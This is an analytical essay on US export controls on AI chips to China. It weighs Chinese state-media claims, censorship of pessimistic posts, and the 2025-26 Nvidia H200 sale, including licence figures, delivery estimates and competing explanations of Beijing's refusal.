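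By November 2026 Global Times was describing the development of Chinese technology as "an active choice", no longer just a reluctant response to American restrictions. Its example was iFlytek, a speech-recognition company whose chairman had explained why it trains its models on Chinese chips. But iFlytek had little choice, because the United States had put it on the Entity List in 2019.

Chinese chips also improved a great deal between 2021 and 2026, so some of the growing confidence is justified. But Beijing tightened its purchasing rules in the same years, and state media would have had to defend those rules whether or not the chips were good. The changes in tone are a better guide to what Beijing wanted companies to buy than to how well Chinese chips performed.

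### Quoting the other side

Foreign critics of the controls are useful to Chinese state media because they don't seem to be on China's side. The Zhong Sheng columns on tariffs in 2025 cited American experts and institutions partly to influence the debate in the United States, according to the Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym*. On chips, Jensen Huang has been especially helpful. In May 2025 he told a technology conference in Taiwan that the controls had been "a failure", and the Shanghai outlet Shine built an opinion article, *Why Nvidia is blasting US export controls as a failure*, around the remark. The article mentions that Nvidia was losing billions because of the controls, but treats the losses as proof of American folly and never as a reason to discount Huang's opinion.

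Forecasts quoted from other sources need similar care. *Higher walls, stronger innovation* cites a Morgan Stanley projection that China will supply about 86 per cent of its own AI chips by 2030. It puts the share at 41 per cent in 2026, the same figure that the newsletter Eye on China gave for 2025, while CSIS cites a projection of 50 per cent for 2026. None of these percentages measures how many chips China has. The commentary also quotes Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, thanking the United States for its pressure. His remark supports the claim that the controls backfire, but Huawei sells replacements for American chips and so has an interest in describing the controls as a benefit.

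Beijing complains about minor irritants as well as policies that hurt it, so its anger doesn't prove that a policy is working. Americans who favour a hard line on China sometimes infer that it does. Yu's *China's Rage Machine* calls the Party's outrage "a symptom of constraint". Yu was writing about Taiwan, Latin America and the Middle East, but people can easily apply the same reasoning to chips and say that China wouldn't complain about controls that didn't hurt.

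Beijing's requests in negotiations are better evidence than its complaints, because asking for one thing usually means giving up another. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted the United States to ease controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. This suggests they saw memory as a bottleneck, and production estimates and prices also indicate that it is one.

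Companies' warnings to investors are also stronger evidence. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come late. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Both men run listed companies and gain little from frightening shareholders, though a shortage is a convenient excuse for a late model.

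### The "darkest hour" post

In November 2026 Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, published an online post titled "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour". It circulated widely in the industry before someone took it down, according to a report by the news agency AFP in The Korea Times. AFP did not establish who removed the post or why. Government censors may have ordered its removal, the platform may have acted out of caution, or Chen may have deleted it himself.

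The post's removal is weak evidence that it was true or that Beijing was hiding damage to Chinese AI, because a censor worried about falling share prices would remove an alarming post whether it was accurate or exaggerated. If the authorities were responsible, the removal would show that they disliked the post's tone or reach.

They had not banned the subject. Chen later told AFP, under his own name, that the mood among developers was "worried". Lau and Wu spoke openly about shortages, and Global Times printed Chen Jing's warning about training. A dramatic headline that spreads quickly may be tolerated less than a sober remark on a call with analysts.

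In an earlier case, in early 2023, former TSMC employee Wu Zihao wrote that even with a huge national effort, factories using only Chinese equipment would be making 28-nanometre chips in 2030, a technology from about 2011. He attacked the industry's overconfidence and called self-aggrandising talk "pure ignorance". Zhang and Welch recount that the essay disappeared from WeChat and other platforms within a day. Xinhua itself had published a similar complaint about boasting two years before. The two cases suggest that voicing pessimism about chips became riskier after the controls, though they are too few to establish a pattern.

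Writers also censor themselves. In a September 2026 blog post, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu broke off a passage about a possible communist future, saying he was worried it wouldn't get past the censors. ChinaTalk found the rest of the post still online five days later.

Removal and self-censorship make the posts that remain online an unreliable guide to the industry's mood. Suppose engineers publish 100 posts, half of them gloomy, and 20 of the gloomy ones are removed. A reader would then find 30 gloomy posts out of 80, or 38 per cent, and conclude that most engineers were optimistic. The pessimism that remains is best treated as a minimum.

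### Whether the messages change minds

Li and colleagues studied over a million People's Daily articles from 1993 to 2022 and found that foreign news fell from more than 14,000 articles a year to fewer than 7,000 after 2013. Leaders' own commentary on foreign affairs replaced it as they consolidated power. People's Daily is therefore less useful than it was for learning about events abroad, but more useful for learning what the leader wants officials to say. Li and colleagues warn that Chinese elites who depend on it may misjudge the outside world. If so, some officials may have read that the controls are failing so often that they sincerely believe it.

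Li and colleagues also describe work by another political scientist, Haifeng Huang, who found that people in China with more exposure to propaganda believe more strongly in the government's ability to keep order, but don't approve of it more. Heavy-handed propaganda can reduce approval. On this view, the claim that controls cannot stop China may be effective even if it convinces no one, because it shows people what they are expected to say in public.

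Experiments on how Chinese government messages affect foreign audiences have had mixed results. Daniel Mattingly of Yale and colleagues showed people in 19 countries real Chinese government messages and found that these improved opinions of China's political system. In an earlier experiment in India, Mattingly and James Sundquist found that Chinese diplomats' posts about aid and friendship improved views of China, while posts attacking the United States did little and could backfire. The ministries' statements on the controls resemble the attacks more than the posts about aid and friendship.

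None of these studies is about chips, and an experiment that changes opinions for a few minutes doesn't show that messages change policy. Any influence Chinese messaging has on US chip rules would be hard to isolate, because Nvidia makes some of the same arguments in Washington and its chief executive can make them to the president in person.

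## A worked case: the H200 sale and the claims made about it

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Over the next year the US government approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of the chips, the Chinese government kept most of them out, and Nvidia stopped shipping. Officials, legislators and analysts had predicted what the sale would do, and most of those predictions can now be compared with what happened.

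### From approval to halt

Beijing had already turned down a weaker chip, the H20, in the summer of 2025, which left some 700,000 chips meant for China idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. The H200 has over six times the H20's processing power. Trump said the US government would take 25 per cent of the sales. He also said the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, as Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports.

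Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s, at roughly $27,000 each, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. The Chinese government was less keen. Officials held emergency meetings, and one proposal would have required companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

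On 13 January 2026 BIS issued the rule for these sales. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, and it now agreed to judge each application separately. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describe the main conditions:

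- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The exporter must certify that American customers have enough chips and that production for China won't take factory capacity from them.
- China may receive at most half as many chips as American customers do.
- Buyers need adequate security procedures, and the exporter must identify remote users in countries of concern.

The rule also excludes military users. A day later Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the testing requirement brings each chip into the United States, where the government can collect the tariff, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains. The detour may have had a legal purpose, because American law forbids the government to charge for export licences.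 The Office of Rep. Amo raised this point against the original plan.

By mid-May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had sold them none, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping that month, Trump said the Chinese hadn't bought any "because they chose not to". In July Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could have limited numbers for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports this, and also that Beijing still had not approved large-scale imports by early November.

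Sales did pick up in the autumn. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the three months to 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Nvidia may have stopped shipping for several reasons. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) repeats a Georgetown University researcher's remark that China had largely refused delivery even before the halt. Huang, the main advocate of the sales, had resigned a week before the halt, and BIS had issued its rule on remote access the day before it. Stopping also cost Nvidia little, since $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in revenue it reported for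 the quarter. Huang has since returned, but in early December the company was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

### How many H200s reached China

The largest figures come from licence data that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released after Nvidia's halt. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists some of the buyers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia. The taxi company Didi and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each buy about as many from AMD. Those AMD approvals come to roughly 225,000 chips, so Nvidia's share of the approved chips is at most about three-quarters.

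The data listed these orders as "not shipped". If that status dates from May, when the data ends, it is consistent with Nvidia's later sales. Most of the other apparent conflicts also disappear once each figure is dated and clearly defined.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| To May | House committee, in Mathur | Nvidia and AMD chips approved for sale | 879,868 |
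| Mid-May | Brookings | H200s sold | None |
| 14 July | Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department, in Shepardson and Freifeld | H200s shipped | "Very few" |
| August to October | Nvidia, in The Straits Times | Sales of all licensed Hopper chips | $2.4 billion |
| Early November | CNA, citing unnamed sources | H200s obtained by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |
| Early November | CNA, citing unnamed sources | H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |

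At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s. The true number is probably lower, because Financial Express points out that the sum includes other Hopper products, though large discounts would raise it. If "several" companies means three to six, 10,000 chips each comes to 30,000 to 60,000. A reasonable estimate is that 30,000 to 90,000 licensed H200s had reached Chinese buyers by late October, or 3 to 10 per cent of the number approved. Some buyers also got small quantities through intermediaries.

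The stockpile in Hong Kong is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same price, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia said it had sold to China that quarter. Either most of the chips still belonged to Nvidia or a distributor, or the two people who gave the figure overstated it.

An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the chips delivered add 3 to 10 per cent to the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year. The chips in Hong Kong would add about 70 per cent.

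In August Nvidia (2026) said that its forecast for the quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China, but it then sold $2.4 billion worth there. The company had left uncertain sales out of its forecast, which is different from expecting none. Kress's November statement is stronger evidence because it describes what Nvidia was doing.

### What officials said in favour of the sale

David Sacks, the White House adviser who led AI policy, argued that selling advanced chips would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had made a similar case for selling the H20, saying it would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Both men were defending their own administration's policy, and neither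 was well placed to know whether Beijing would let companies buy the chips.

Lutnick's department also decides on the licences that bring in the government's 25 per cent share. That share would have been about $6 billion if all 879,868 approved chips had sold for $27,000 each. The Office of Rep. Amo argued that this revenue gives officials a reason to approve more chips than is good for national security. BIS approved only a quarter of the chips companies asked for, which is some evidence that revenue did not drive its decisions, though BIS may still have been considering other applications.

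The administration's estimates of Huawei's output changed along with its policy. In June 2025, while Washington was blocking the H20, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, which made the controls look effective. In December, reports on the H200 decision said that White House officials expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its 910C chips in 2026. That figure made the controls look pointless, but a letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) disputed the assessment behind it.

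The two figures come from different offices and cover different years, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. But each was wrong in the direction that supported the policy at the time. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 chips for 2025, many with foreign parts, and about 430,000 910Cs for 2026.

White House officials were also impressed that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. They were right about rated speed, since the Huawei system is about 1.8 times as fast, but it uses 384 chips to Nvidia's 72. Comparing single systems also reveals almost nothing about how much compute Huawei can supply. If Huawei put every 910C it makes this year into these systems, it would have about 1,100 of them, while Nvidia's output would fill around 80,000 NVL72s.

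### What legislators said against it

Senator Elizabeth Warren said the decision "risks turbo-charging China's bid for technological and military dominance". Her warning is weak evidence that the sale was dangerous, because she belongs to the opposition and often criticises large companies, and would probably have objected anyway. A warning about a risk is also hard to prove wrong. She and Representative Gregory Meeks also asked the Commerce Department how many AI chips China could make. That request is more informative, because a high answer would have supported the sale she opposed.

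Mast took a larger political risk by opposing a policy of his own party's president. His bill to let Congress block chip sales angered many of Trump's supporters, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). That makes his concern more believable. He did not break with the administration completely, though, since he told colleagues that he had used its technical advice in revising the bill (Roll Call, 2026). He also stood to gain, because the bill would give his committee more power.

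Mast's claims vary in quality. The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make* (2026) quotes him as saying in May that every chip sold to China was "a little Chinese hacker", a claim nobody can test. The licence data he released is far better evidence, since BIS could contradict a false number. But he chose which number to publish, and 879,868 approvals make the policy look much more generous than the deliveries do. The release also drew attention to approvals for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, though that listing doesn't by itself make them military users under the January rule.

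The Justice Department undercut the administration's case. In the same month as Trump's announcement, it said it had broken up a network that smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s to China, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). It called such chips "integral to modern military applications", a phrase Meeks and Warren quoted to Kessler in a letter reported in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. Prosecutors benefit from making smuggled goods sound dangerous, but they had no reason to embarrass the president, so their description deserves more weight than the same words from his opponents.

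### What each argument predicted

Most of these claims were about what would happen if China received H200s in large numbers. It didn't, so the episode couldn't test them, though it did test the claims about how Beijing would respond.

| Argument | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks and Lutnick: sales keep China dependent and discourage Huawei | Chinese companies buy many H200s, and demand for Huawei's chips weakens | Beijing blocked most purchases; Huawei sold out and raised its prices |
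| White House officials: Huawei is catching up | "A few million" 910Cs in 2026 | About 430,000, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| Warren and Mast: sales strengthen China's AI and military | A large increase in Chinese compute | Not tested; at most about 90,000 chips arrived |
| McGuire: three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 | The same | Not tested; China received at most 3 per cent of that number |
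| Witness at a January 2026 House hearing: Beijing won't accept dependence on Nvidia | Beijing limits purchases even when Washington allows them | Correct |

In testimony published by FDD (2026), the witness called the idea of addicting China to American chips a myth. The forecast was easy, since Beijing had refused the H20 five months earlier, but Sacks and Lutnick had the same information. At the same hearing Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called the sale a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). He also dismissed Sacks's argument as a fantasy. His two objections conflict, because the sale can't supercharge China's military if Beijing turns the chips away.

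### Three explanations of Beijing's refusal

McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China's refusal of chips such as the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". McGuire reasoned that China was so short of compute that any American chip would help, so Beijing must either be holding out for something better or have failed to grasp how few chips it could make. McGuire thought the first far more likely. This reasoning omits the possibility that Beijing understood the shortage and accepted it to support its own chipmakers.

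The theory that Beijing refused the H20 to get a better chip had some support at the time. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip" in trade talks, after earlier denying any such link. Five months after the H20 went back on sale, Washington offered the H200, which fits the theory. But the theory also implies that Beijing would then accept the better chip, and it mostly didn't. Beijing could have been holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The American trade representative said that chip controls were not a major topic when Trump and Xi met in May, but he had a reason to play down any bargaining over them.

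Beijing may be refusing the H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers. Brookings compares the refusal with China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. In the early 2000s Beijing kept both out of domestic payments, though they ran better networks than the Chinese newcomer UnionPay. It lost a World Trade Organization case in 2012 and still didn't license Mastercard until 2020. Merchants put up with worse service while UnionPay improved. On this account, Beijing accepts somewhat weaker AI models now to have a strong chip industry later. The idea of tying each H200 to purchases of Chinese chips fits this explanation closely.

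Beijing may also have refused the H200 because it feared dependence or tampering. Washington allowed the H20, banned it, and allowed it again within two years, so a Chinese company that built its data centres around the H200 might lose its supply too. Brookings gives this risk as another reason for the refusal. Nvidia's halt in November came less than a year after Trump's offer, which suggests that the worry was sensible but doesn't prove that it was Beijing's motive. The fear of tampering dates from talk of backdoors during the 2025 campaign against the H20.

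| Evidence | If a ploy | If protection | If fear | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | Few until Washington concedes more | For work that Chinese chips do badly | Small, and none for sensitive work | Some H200s allowed for training; Chinese chips preferred for inference |
| Use of Nvidia chips abroad | Allowed | Allowed, especially for training | Discouraged, since Washington can cut it off | Common; Beijing objected when Washington limited it |
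| Reversal | Once Washington offers a better chip | Once Chinese chips can compete | Only if trust returns | No large-scale imports 11 months after the H200 offer |

The exemption for training reveals the most about China's motives. Huawei's chips are weakest at training, so a government that wanted to protect Huawei with the least harm to its AI labs would exempt it. If the government mainly feared tampering, it would be unlikely to reserve suspect chips for its companies' most valuable models. Fear of dependence fits better, since a small quota limits how much China would lose if the US reversed its decision.

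Chinese labs' use of Nvidia chips abroad is also evidence against a strong fear of tampering. The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* mentions a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwells. Beijing's objection to the November limits on renting adds little evidence, because Beijing objects to almost every American restriction.

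### Updating the odds

The likelihood-ratio method also works with three explanations. The updated probability of each is its starting probability multiplied by how likely it makes the evidence, scaled so that the three add up to 100 per cent. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. They assume that one of the three explanations is Beijing's main motive, although Beijing could well have more than one.

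| | Ploy | Protection | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of blocking large-scale imports for most of a year after the H200 offer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability after that evidence | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| Chance of allowing some chips for training but favouring Chinese ones for inference | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Probability after both | 11% | 59% | 30% |

Someone who began by giving the ploy 60 per cent and the other two explanations 20 each would end at 27 per cent for the ploy and 48 for protection. The ranking of protection over fear is less secure because it rests entirely on the training exemption. If that exemption were as likely under fear as under protection, each would end at about 46 per cent from equal starting odds. McGuire could still be right about the H20, since Beijing could have refused that chip as a tactic and the H200 to protect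 Huawei.

### What follows for the futility and backfire claims

Brookings also makes a version of the futility claim, that Chinese companies don't need American chips because they can design models around Chinese ones. The buyers' behaviour contradicts this. They ordered about three times as many H200s as Nvidia had in stock. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to CNA. Nvidia's price for a set of eight chips had been about $214,000, and the server's other parts don't account for most of the difference.

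That price is poor evidence of how well the American controls work, though, because Washington had licensed the H200 and Beijing's block kept most of the chips out. The American rules may have reduced China's supply of this class of chip very little in 2026. The price of more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server is better evidence, since Washington still bans those chips.

The episode counts heavily against one version of the backfire claim, that selling more chips now would keep China dependent and hold Huawei back. Washington offered the chips, Beijing mostly refused them, and Huawei's order book stayed full. Critics can still argue another version, that years of shifting controls had already taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers before Trump made his offer. Nvidia earned 26 per cent of its revenue in China in 2021, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot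 China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025), so Beijing tolerated far greater dependence before the controls. But the comparison with Visa and Mastercard weakens this argument, because Beijing kept them out for two decades without any American export ban to provoke it.

Nobody knows whether a large supply of H200s would have taken sales from Huawei, or how much it would have helped Chinese labs. Nvidia's cheaper RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that American rules allow, may provide a better test. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of them, for a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Beijing lets the cards in, the protection explanation will look weaker, because they would compete with Huawei's chips for customers who need inference. If Beijing blocks them too, it will have denied Chinese companies more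 Nvidia chips than Huawei can make in a year.
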